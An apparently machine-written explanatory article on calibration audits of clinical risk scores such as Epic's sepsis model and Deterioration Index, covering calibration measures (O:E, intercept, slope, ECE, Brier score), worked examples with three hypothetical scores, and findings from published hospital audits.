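# Calibration audits of clinical risk scores and the incentives they give vendors and hospitals

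## What clinical risk scores are and who checks them

A clinical risk score is a number that software computes to estimate a patient's risk of an event such as sepsis, transfer to intensive care or death. In many American hospitals, the electronic health record now calculates these scores automatically for every inpatient, around the clock. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals ran predictive software inside the health record in 2024. About nine in ten of those hospitals used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients, and four in five got at least some of it from their health record vendor. That vendor is often Epic Systems, which held 41.3% of the US inpatient market in 2025, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic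 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

A calibration audit checks a score's predictions against what then happened to the patients, including whether the predicted risks match how often the predicted events occurred. Anyone with the data can do one.

### One sepsis score through a hospital stay

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. The case for having a computer monitor every patient for it is that sepsis is hard to recognise early and delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an association of 4% higher mortality with each hour of delay.

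When a patient comes into the emergency department of a hospital that runs version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, staff enter the patient's age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as drawing 66 features from these entries and the record of earlier visits. Every 15 minutes, the model produces a new score from 0 to 100, even if some data are missing. At Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, the software treated an empty oxygen field as room air and used whatever other data were available.

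Epic advises hospitals to disregard sepsis scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores fluctuate too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed this advice at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria for sepsis before the model had a usable score for them.

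A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues point out. Tuttle and colleagues likewise write that the score is not "an absolute probability". Anyone testing calibration must therefore first settle which probability a given score stands for.

The hospital sets the threshold, the score at which the software alerts someone. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, and health systems then adjust it after looking at their own data, ending up with very different thresholds. According to Wong and colleagues, catching 60% of sepsis cases would have required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Version 1 ran on a different scale in practice. Epic recommended 6, while one site in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* used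 10.

Hospitals also differ in what happens when a patient's score crosses a threshold. In the two Houston emergency departments studied in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a doctor or nurse who opened the chart of a patient scoring 6 or more got a pop-up that interrupted their work. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate system that Ochsner Health, based in Louisiana, built around Epic's sepsis algorithm. Ochsner sorted patients into four risk bands and interrupted staff only for the top two. The nurse's alert contained three questions, in order: do the symptoms suggest infection, are at least two listed signs present, and is there organ dysfunction that a chronic condition does not explain? Three yes answers prompted the nurse to start a protocol, under which the nurse could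 order a lactate test, check vital signs more often and start a timer that the whole team could see. The doctor's alert appeared when the doctor entered orders or notes, and the doctor could decline it by choosing a reason, such as that the patient did not clinically have sepsis. Most of these refusals silenced the alert for 24 hours.

Over six months, nurses at Ochsner answered yes three times for 237 patients. Staff started the treatment protocol for 39 of them. For 182 of the others, the recorded reason for not starting it was that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. Accuracy figures alone will not show when a correct alert adds nothing to a patient's care.

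Hospitals can also switch the alerts off. The University of Michigan did so in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

### The Epic scores and their rivals

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small to limit how much the model fits noise in its training data. The weights are fixed, so rural and university hospitals get the same formula. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and Epic dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also counts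 antibiotic orders among its inputs, so the score goes up after a doctor has already begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis.

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the previous ones. Epic trained it using a newer clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ dysfunction in a patient whose doctors have ordered cultures and antibiotics. The larger change is that a hospital can train version 2 on its own past patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Epic still controls much of the design. At Mass General Brigham, it fixed the architecture, inputs and training settings, and the hospital matched those inputs to its own records and ran the training.

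The Epic Deterioration Index, released in 2017, predicts a wider range of outcomes. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a method related to version 1's but designed for outcomes ranked by severity. Epic trained it to predict an escalation of care within 12 hours (a move to intensive care, or a call for the rapid response or resuscitation team) or death within 38 hours. It too gives a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and because it covers two levels of severity, a hospital can set both a medium-risk and a high-risk threshold.

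Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* that a score of 65 at Stanford Hospital sent an automatic message to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. No particular step was compulsory. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey instead sends the alerts directly to its rapid response teams, according to Pennic (2026) in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

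Competing scores include the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System for sepsis and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of Britain's Royal College of Physicians. Anyone can look up how NEWS works, but *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published the Deterioration Index's parameters or training procedure.

### Why most alarms are false

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the event scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. About 10% of patients given a 10% risk should have the event. A score can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a vendor halved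 every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score, the score would rank patients just as well but predict only half their actual risk.

Prevalence is the share of patients in the audited group who have the event. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and it depends heavily on prevalence. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without training it on local data, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The AUROC, calculated from the highest score in each stay, was 0.86, which most clinicians would call good. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the sepsis cases and did not flag 87.6% of the other patients.

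Among 1,000 such stays, about 33 involve sepsis, and the model flags 20 of them. It also wrongly flags 12.4% of the other 967, or 120 patients. So 140 patients trigger an alert and 20 of them have sepsis, a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. The PPV is low because there are so many more patients without sepsis than with it that even a modest error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. With the same error rates in a group where 20% had sepsis, more than half the alerts would be true. To reach that level when only 3.3% have sepsis, the model would have to avoid flagging about 98% of patients without sepsis while still flagging 62% of those with it.

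Sepsis occurred in 2.2% to 7.1% of encounters at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, so this arithmetic applies nearly everywhere. PPVs there ranged from 13% to 26%, and AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Factors other than prevalence also affect PPV. In the Boston data, patients over 69 had ten times the sepsis rate of those under 34, but a smaller share of their alerts were correct (13.7% against 22.9%), because at a threshold of 25 the model flagged nearly a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis.

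A hospital can raise the alert threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it will miss more cases. The right balance depends on the burden each alert creates, which is small if a nurse only glances at a chart and larger if a patient gets a course of unnecessary antibiotics.

A score can produce these results and still be well calibrated. If 14.5% of flagged patients develop sepsis and their predicted risks average 14.5%, the predictions for that group are right on average, and the flagged patients have more than four times the ordinary risk. If a vendor instead gave all 31,951 stays a risk of 3.3%, the predicted number of cases would match the observed number, but the score would be useless because it would be the same for every patient.

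The main question for audits is whether current measures reward vendors for matching predictions to the average event rate rather than for distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Correcting the average of an informative score is easy and often useful, because sicker patients still get higher scores. But giving every patient a prediction close to the average destroys the information that made the score worth using.

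### Who does the checking

The vendor checks a score first. Epic tested version 2 on data from the same three health systems whose patients it had used to develop the model, and it makes the full documentation available to its customers. The company decides what such a check covers. Byrd and colleagues note that Epic did not report the Deterioration Index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

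The second check belongs to the hospital or health system that uses the score (the deployer). The cleanest method is to run the score in silent mode, where the software computes and stores the scores without showing them to clinicians, so they cannot affect patients' care or outcomes. Mass General Brigham did this for almost six months in 2024, across 198,494 encounters, before deciding whether to use version 2. The University of Minnesota's health system did the same with the Deterioration Index in eight hospitals. Others test the model only after it has gone live. For example, the four sites that Wong and colleagues studied were already relying on version 1's alerts and could not turn them off for a trial.

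How often hospitals check their models is harder to determine. In the 2024 survey used by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored models after launch. For all or most of their models, the shares fell to 71% and 58%. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy, although the respondent was typically the chief information officer. Two-thirds gave responsibility to a dedicated committee and 60% to department heads, with many naming several bodies. These figures are self-reported, only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and "accuracy" could mean ranking, calibration or just a look at the vendor's materials. Wong and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that health systems commonly adopt such tools without internal validation.

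Academic groups supply most of the published evidence. The best-known example is the University of Michigan's 2021 study of version 1, which found discrimination well below the vendor's figures and drew public attention to the issue. Academic and hospital audits overlap, since the researchers usually work at the hospital whose data they use. The published evidence is therefore weighted towards large teaching systems. Small and independent hospitals, which have the fewest people to run a check, seldom appear in it.

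Regulators mostly check risk scores by reviewing what companies submit. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that its sepsis monitor had received a 510(k) clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* reports that the company called the clearance the first for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. If so, Epic's sepsis model had by then been in use in hospitals for eight years without a clearance.

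Calibration gets the least attention in these checks. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside validations of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They wanted to compare calibration as well as discrimination, but could not because most of the studies had not reported calibration.

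## How calibration is measured

A hospital might audit three risk scores on 1,000 stays, in 40 of which the patient develops sepsis. Score A gives 100 patients a 25% risk, and 25 of them develop sepsis. It gives the other 900 a 1.67% risk, and 15 of them develop it. Score B gives all 1,000 patients the average risk of 4%. Score C gives the same 100 patients as A a 50% risk and everyone else 5%.

Real scores produce far more than two values, but an auditor can work out every measure for these three by hand. A's predicted risks are right, and it separates high-risk patients from the rest. B's predicted risks are right on average, but it doesn't separate patients at all. C separates patients exactly as well as A does, but its predicted risks are much too high.

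### Four levels of calibration

People use the word "calibrated" for several different standards. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe four, each stricter than the one before:

- **Mean calibration:** the average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- **Weak calibration:** the predictions also have the right spread, so they are neither too extreme nor too close to the average.
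- **Moderate calibration:** predicted risk matches observed frequency at every value of the score, not just on average. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every value r of the score S.
- **Strong calibration:** the predicted risk is right for every possible combination of the score's inputs, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.

A score that meets one standard of calibration also meets the looser ones, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes. Like most of the literature, that paper uses unqualified "calibration" to mean moderate calibration.

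### The average and the spread

The simplest check of mean calibration is the observed/expected ratio, or O:E. If yᵢ is 1 when patient i has the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is that patient's predicted risk, then

O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

Score A predicts 100 × 0.25 + 900 × 0.0167 = 40 cases, and 40 occur, so its O:E is 1. Score B predicts 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, so its O:E is also 1. Score C predicts 50 + 45 = 95, so its O:E is 0.42. A ratio below 1 means the score overestimates risk. O:E is easy to interpret, but a score that is too high for some patients and too low for others can still have an O:E of 1.

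The calibration intercept measures the same thing in terms of odds. A risk of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The auditor fits the model

logit P(y = 1) = a + logit(p)

and the fitted a is the intercept. It is 0 when predictions are right on average, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. For Score C it is −1.11, which means the real odds are about a third of the predicted odds. That is true of both groups. C gives the flagged patients even odds when their real odds are 1 to 3, and gives the others 1 to 19 when theirs are 1 to 59.

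Readers of audits should check the sign convention for the calibration intercept. An intercept above 0 usually indicates underestimation, but *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, an audit of a score in use at a large health system, describes it as overestimation.

To measure spread, the auditor lets the model also multiply the logit by a number b, the calibration slope:

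logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its training data, typically produces a slope below 1. Because the logit is undefined at 0 and 1, an auditor must move predictions of exactly 0 or 1 slightly inward before calculating the slope. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) moves them by one millionth.

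Score C has an almost perfect slope of 1.01 because its odds are too high by nearly the same factor in both groups. If someone flattened Score A so that the 100 high-risk patients got 13% and the other 900 got 3%, the predicted total would still be 13 + 27 = 40 cases and O:E would still be 1, but the slope would be 1.89. The slope can therefore reveal that a score has drifted towards the average, as long as its predictions still differ between patients. Score B gives every patient the same prediction, so its slope cannot be estimated, and the audit would leave that row blank instead of showing a bad result.

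Gupta, Harrison and colleagues tested a score for deterioration in COVID-19 patients on 8,239 people in London whose data they had not used to build it (*Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, 2021). The AUROC was 0.77, the intercept 0.00 and the slope 0.96. A coronary artery disease model that Van Calster and colleagues (2019) discuss did much worse on patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme.

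A score can have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 and still lack moderate calibration, because the two values describe only a straight line on the logit scale. For example, its predictions can be too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends.

### Calibration plots and expected calibration error

An auditor checks calibration across the whole range of predicted risk with a calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, which has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. For a well-calibrated score, the points lie on the diagonal. Auditors usually either sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into 5 or 10 groups of equal size and plot one point per group, or fit a smooth curve. Score A gives two points on the diagonal, at 1.67% and 25%, and Score B gives one, at 4%. Score C gives two points below the diagonal.

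Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the plot into one number. If group k contains nₖ of the N patients, has a mean predicted risk of pₖ and has an observed event rate of oₖ, then

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |pₖ − oₖ|

Score C has an ECE of 0.1 × |0.50 − 0.25| + 0.9 × |0.05 − 0.0167| = 0.055, an average error of 5.5 percentage points. Scores A and B both have an ECE of 0, so an auditor who looks only at ECE cannot tell the one that identifies a tenth of the patients with 25 of the 40 cases from the one that identifies no higher-risk group.

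ECE can also be low for very bad predictions when the event is rare. A score that gave every patient a risk of 0% would have an ECE of 0.04, lower than Score C's. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that a constant prediction can even get a lower ECE than the true probabilities.

ECE also depends on how the auditor groups the patients. The flattened version of Score A gives predictions of 13% and 3%. If the auditor divides the scale into ten equal bins, the two values fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.0133 = 0.024. If the auditor uses five equal bins, both values fall into the 0% to 20% bin, and the ECE is 0 because the average prediction and the observed rate in that bin are both 4%.

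Changing the number of bins can also change a calibration diagram on real data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the calibration of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their sample was only 86 days, but they cite reports of similar instability in large datasets.

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of patients. Using data modelled on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that bins with equal counts gave consistently less biased estimates, and that the best number of bins depended on the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a number of bins that minimises its bound on the bias. The choice between equal widths and equal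 counts matters for sepsis scores because most patients are at low risk. With ten bins of equal width, 900 of Score A's 1,000 patients fall in the lowest one.

Random variation can produce a nonzero expected calibration error (ECE) even when a model is correct. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each and found that the exactly correct model had an average ECE of 0.033. An ECE of that size in a comparable audit is therefore not evidence that the score is miscalibrated.

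The integrated calibration index replaces the bins with a smooth curve and averages the gap between each patient's predicted risk and the curve. This avoids arbitrary bin edges, but the result depends on the smoothing method. Neither number shows whether the predictions were too high or too low, or for which patients. For these reasons, the 2024 guidance recommends the plot itself, preferably smoothed and with confidence intervals, over any summary of it. It also recommends plotting the distribution of predicted risks separately for patients with and without the event. For Score B, both distributions would be a single spike at 4%, making the problem obvious.

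An older tool, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, groups patients in a similar way and gives a p-value. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it in both papers. The test often misses serious errors in small samples and flags trivial ones in very large samples. Its p-value also does not indicate the size or direction of an error.

### Why Score B counts as calibrated

Score B meets the standard for moderate calibration, since 4% of the patients given a predicted risk of 4% develop sepsis. It fails only strong calibration, which requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs, because its predictions are wrong for the 100 patients whom Score A identifies.

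Nobody can fully check strong calibration, because a patient's outcome is observable but their true risk is not, and most exact combinations of inputs occur once or never. The abstract that presented the four levels of calibration at a 2016 conference has a title ending "strong calibration occurs only in utopia" and was printed in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*.

Checking calibration within subgroups can expose a score like B, but only if the auditor thinks to examine characteristics that are related to the event. The subgroups can be based on characteristics the score doesn't use. The malnutrition audit checked calibration by race, gender, hospital, type of hospital and type of insurance. In the Boston data, sepsis was far more common among older patients, so a constant prediction would have been much too low for the old and much too high for the young.

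### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. For Score A, the 25 flagged patients with sepsis each contribute (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625, and the 75 without it each contribute 0.0625. Adding the contributions of the other 900 patients and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0335. Score B gets 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, and Score C gets 0.0408.

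The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is lowest only when the predictions are the true probabilities. This makes it much harder to game than ECE. When many patients share the same prediction, it also splits exactly into three parts. Using the same groups as before, and writing ȳ for the overall event rate:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (pₖ − oₖ)². This is the calibration error, with squared gaps, and lower is better.
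- Resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (oₖ − ȳ)². This is how far the groups' event rates lie from the average, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ). This depends only on the event rate, so no score can change it.

Uncertainty is 0.0384 for all three scores. Score A's resolution is 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.04)² + 0.9 × (0.0167 − 0.04)² = 0.0049, and Score C has the same resolution because it sorts patients into the same two groups.

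| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the 100 patients with 25 cases | 25% | 4% | 50% |
| Prediction for the 900 patients with 15 cases | 1.67% | 4% | 5% |
| O:E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | cannot be estimated | 1.01 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.055 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.0073 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0049 | 0 | 0.0049 |
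| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0335 | 0.0384 | 0.0408 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score ranks A ahead of B. But it ranks B ahead of C, because C's calibration error (0.0073) outweighs the benefit of sorting patients by risk (0.0049). An auditor who used only the Brier score would prefer B, which gives every patient the same risk estimate, to C, which needs only a simple correction.

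Something similar happened with the rain forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues studied. The forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always predicting the average frequency of rain and the 0.234 from a reference forecast based on past climate. Yet the European forecasts separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate reference did, with a discrimination component (a form of resolution) of 0.044 against 0.032. Their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed that advantage.

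The Brier score also does not isolate calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated one set of predictions that were always 10 percentage points too high and another that were randomly 10 points too high or too low. Both sets had a median Brier score of 0.176, although only the first was wrong on average.

Brier scores also can't be compared between hospitals with different patients. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions of smoking scored worse (0.168) than biased predictions of osteoporosis (0.064) because osteoporosis was rarer. The scaled Brier score is one remedy. It is 1 minus the ratio of the score to that of a constant prediction, and it comes to 0.13 for Score A and −0.06 for Score C. If A's two risk levels were the patients' true risks, no score could be expected to do better than 0.13, so a low value doesn't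 necessarily mean poor predictions.

The three-part split is also hard to apply to real scores. If every patient has a different prediction, each group contains one person and reliability equals the whole Brier score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. The auditor then has to group the patients, which brings back the problem of choosing bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead let an algorithm choose the groups, using the isotonic regression described below. Their three parts always combine to give the exact Brier score, and none is ever negative.

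### How many patients an audit needs

A sample of 1,000 stays with 40 cases is too small to judge a score's calibration firmly. Even if Score A's predicted risks were exactly right for every patient, chance alone could put the number of cases anywhere between about 29 and 51, and the O:E ratio anywhere between about 0.72 and 1.28.

In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues repeated a suggestion that a calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. If sepsis occurs in 4% of stays, an audit needs 5,000 stays to include 200 cases. For smaller samples, they accept an audit that reports only the intercept and slope.

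Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that fixed rules like this can be badly wrong, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. For the COVID-19 deterioration score, which predicts an event that 43% of patients had, they calculated that a precise O:E ratio needed 423 patients and a precise AUROC 347, but a precise calibration slope needed 949, of whom 408 would have the event. The slope would need still more patients if the predictions were less spread out.

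Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 audits of that score with 100 patients each, assuming that its predictions were correct. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. With 949 patients, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range of predicted risk. With 2,137 patients, the difference narrowed only slightly, to 5 to 10 points, so the team judged the larger study hard to justify.

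A big health system can easily collect enough data. The Boston data included roughly 1,050 sepsis cases. A small hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and the same sepsis rate would need about three years to collect 200 cases, and its patients and treatments might change in that time.

### Repairing a miscalibrated score

When an audit finds miscalibration, the hospital or vendor can often correct the score without rebuilding it. The simplest correction is an intercept update, which adds the calibration intercept to every patient's logit. For Score C, this changes a predicted risk of 50% to 24.7% and one of 5% to 1.70%, almost exactly matching Score A.

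Logistic recalibration, which is very similar to Platt scaling in machine learning, applies both a and b from the slope model, so it corrects the spread as well as the average. Applying it to Score C gives exactly Score A.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts patients by score. Wherever a group has a lower event rate than the group scoring just below it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their combined rate. It repeats this until the rates never fall as the score rises. With the European rain forecasts, for example, it replaced all predictions between 17% and 38% with 12.5%, and all those between 40% and 81% with 48.1%. Isotonic regression can estimate a separate risk for each group, so it needs more data than an intercept update, which estimates a single number.

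None of these methods makes a score noticeably better at ranking patients. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, which a strictly increasing adjustment preserves. An intercept update is always strictly increasing, and logistic recalibration is strictly increasing when b is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC somewhat because it can give the same risk to patients whom the original score ranked differently.

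For the same reason, AUROC cannot show that a score needs recalibration. In a study of 2 million British patients that Van Calster and colleagues cited in 2019, two models for cardiovascular disease had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated model would have selected 110.

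This kind of adjustment cannot fix Score B, because B gives every patient the same score and would still do so after any adjustment. A vendor could turn Score C into Score A in an afternoon, but would have to build a new model to get from B to A.

Recalibration also changes which patients trigger an alert if the threshold stays the same. The 2024 guidance gives an example with ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, the model's risk estimates were too low, with an O:E of 1.23. Logistic recalibration on the same women brought O:E to 1.00 and reduced the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, while AUROC stayed at 0.911. But more women now exceeded the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, including 98.4% of those with malignant tumours, up from 95.4%, and about 269 with benign tumours, up from 164. Net benefit, which weighs the cases found against the harm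 of false alarms, barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444. A hospital that recalibrates its sepsis score would have to choose a new alert threshold, or its nurses could face a very different number of alerts.

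## What audits of sepsis and deterioration scores have found

Researchers who audit hospital risk scores have published much more about how well the scores rank patients than about whether the predicted risks are right. Where they checked the risks, or published other figures that allow a check, the predictions were mostly too high. Some of Epic's scores resemble Score C in that they rank patients fairly well and need only a simple correction, but others rank patients badly.

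### Version 1 of the sepsis model

The University of Michigan's 2021 audit of version 1 covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (6.6%). The researchers plotted predicted against observed risk and judged the calibration poor. Discrimination was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.63.

At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). By these counts, the sepsis rate was 12.1% among flagged patients and 5.4% among the rest, a little more than a twofold difference. When Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 in Boston, the rates were 14.5% and 1.5%, nearly a tenfold difference.

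Recalibrating version 1 would have brought its predictions into line with outcomes at Michigan. Most patients' predicted risks would then have been close to the 6.6% average, because the score held too little information to justify more extreme predictions. Predictions close to the average therefore don't prove that a vendor has discarded information.

Epic disputed the study, saying that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" and skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before going live (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company argued that a threshold as low as 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, but that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one.

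That is a fair objection to the 18% alert rate, though a higher threshold would have missed at least as many sepsis cases. The objection doesn't apply to the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Jercich notes that the threshold was also within Epic's recommended range.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021) reported that Epic blamed the weak performance on "poor calibration", but Epic's statement was about tuning the threshold. Poor calibration in the statistical sense could not have caused an AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Researchers sometimes use the word loosely too. Tuttle and colleagues expected version 2 to perform better if it were "recalibrated to the data within our health system". Retraining the model on local data might well improve its performance,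 but recalibrating its outputs would not change the ranking.

Epic and the researchers also drew opposite conclusions from the same 183 patients with sepsis, whom the model had flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic presented them as patients staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers pointed out that they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Staff would have had to respond to 6,971 alerts to find them, or 38 for each patient.

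Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan's news service that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was "imprecise".

Other hospitals got results similar to Michigan's. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an audit of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's AUROC from the researchers. The AUROCs ranged from 0.54 at a hospital with a 12.0% sepsis rate to 0.72 at two hospitals with rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker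 patients, which would make the score least helpful at hospitals with the most sepsis.

In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues studied 145,885 emergency department encounters from 2023. Within six hours of an alert, the model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 7.6%, about three times the 2.6% expected from random alerts. Over the whole hospital encounter the PPV rose to 31.4%, but in half of the encounters with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had started.

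Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. Two of the three pooled studies come from the University of Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some of the 922,754 encounters are probably counted twice. The conclusion does not depend on the Michigan studies, because the nine-hospital audit supplied 87% of the encounters and every one of its hospitals had an AUROC below 0.76.

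### The Deterioration Index in silent mode

The clearest finding about calibration is that the Epic Deterioration Index consistently overestimated risk in the University of Minnesota's audit. Byrd and colleagues studied 13,918 stays at two academic and six community hospitals between January and May 2021. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient went onto a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died, which happened in 10.3% of stays. They sorted the predictions into 20 bins and plotted predicted against observed risk.

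The Minnesota hospitals ran the index in silent mode, so nobody there saw the scores. When alerts are live, a nurse may act in time to prevent the deterioration, and the auditor will then count the alert as false, which makes the score look too high. Or a doctor may move the patient to intensive care because of the alert, and since that move counts as deterioration, the score will look right. Neither could happen in silent mode, so the excess must have come from the score itself or from how the auditors measured the outcome.

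The study's definition of the outcome explains some of the gap between predicted and observed rates. Epic also trained the index to predict calls for the rapid response or resuscitation team, but the hospitals' records did not capture those calls in a usable form. Byrd and colleagues had to leave them out, which lowers the observed rate. They read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found that staff had called the rapid response team for seven of them. But the study had already counted all 50 patients, so the sample can't show how many other patients had a call but none of the outcomes the study counted.

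The gap is too large for missing calls to explain easily. Byrd and colleagues looked for a high-risk threshold with a PPV of 10%, about the highest the index could reasonably reach, and found it at a score of 68.3. If that score meant a 68.3% risk, at least 68% of the predictions above the threshold should have been followed by a deterioration. Only 10% were followed by one within the 12 hours the team allowed. To close the gap, missing calls among these high-scoring patients would have to be almost six times as common as ventilation, intensive care transfer and death combined.

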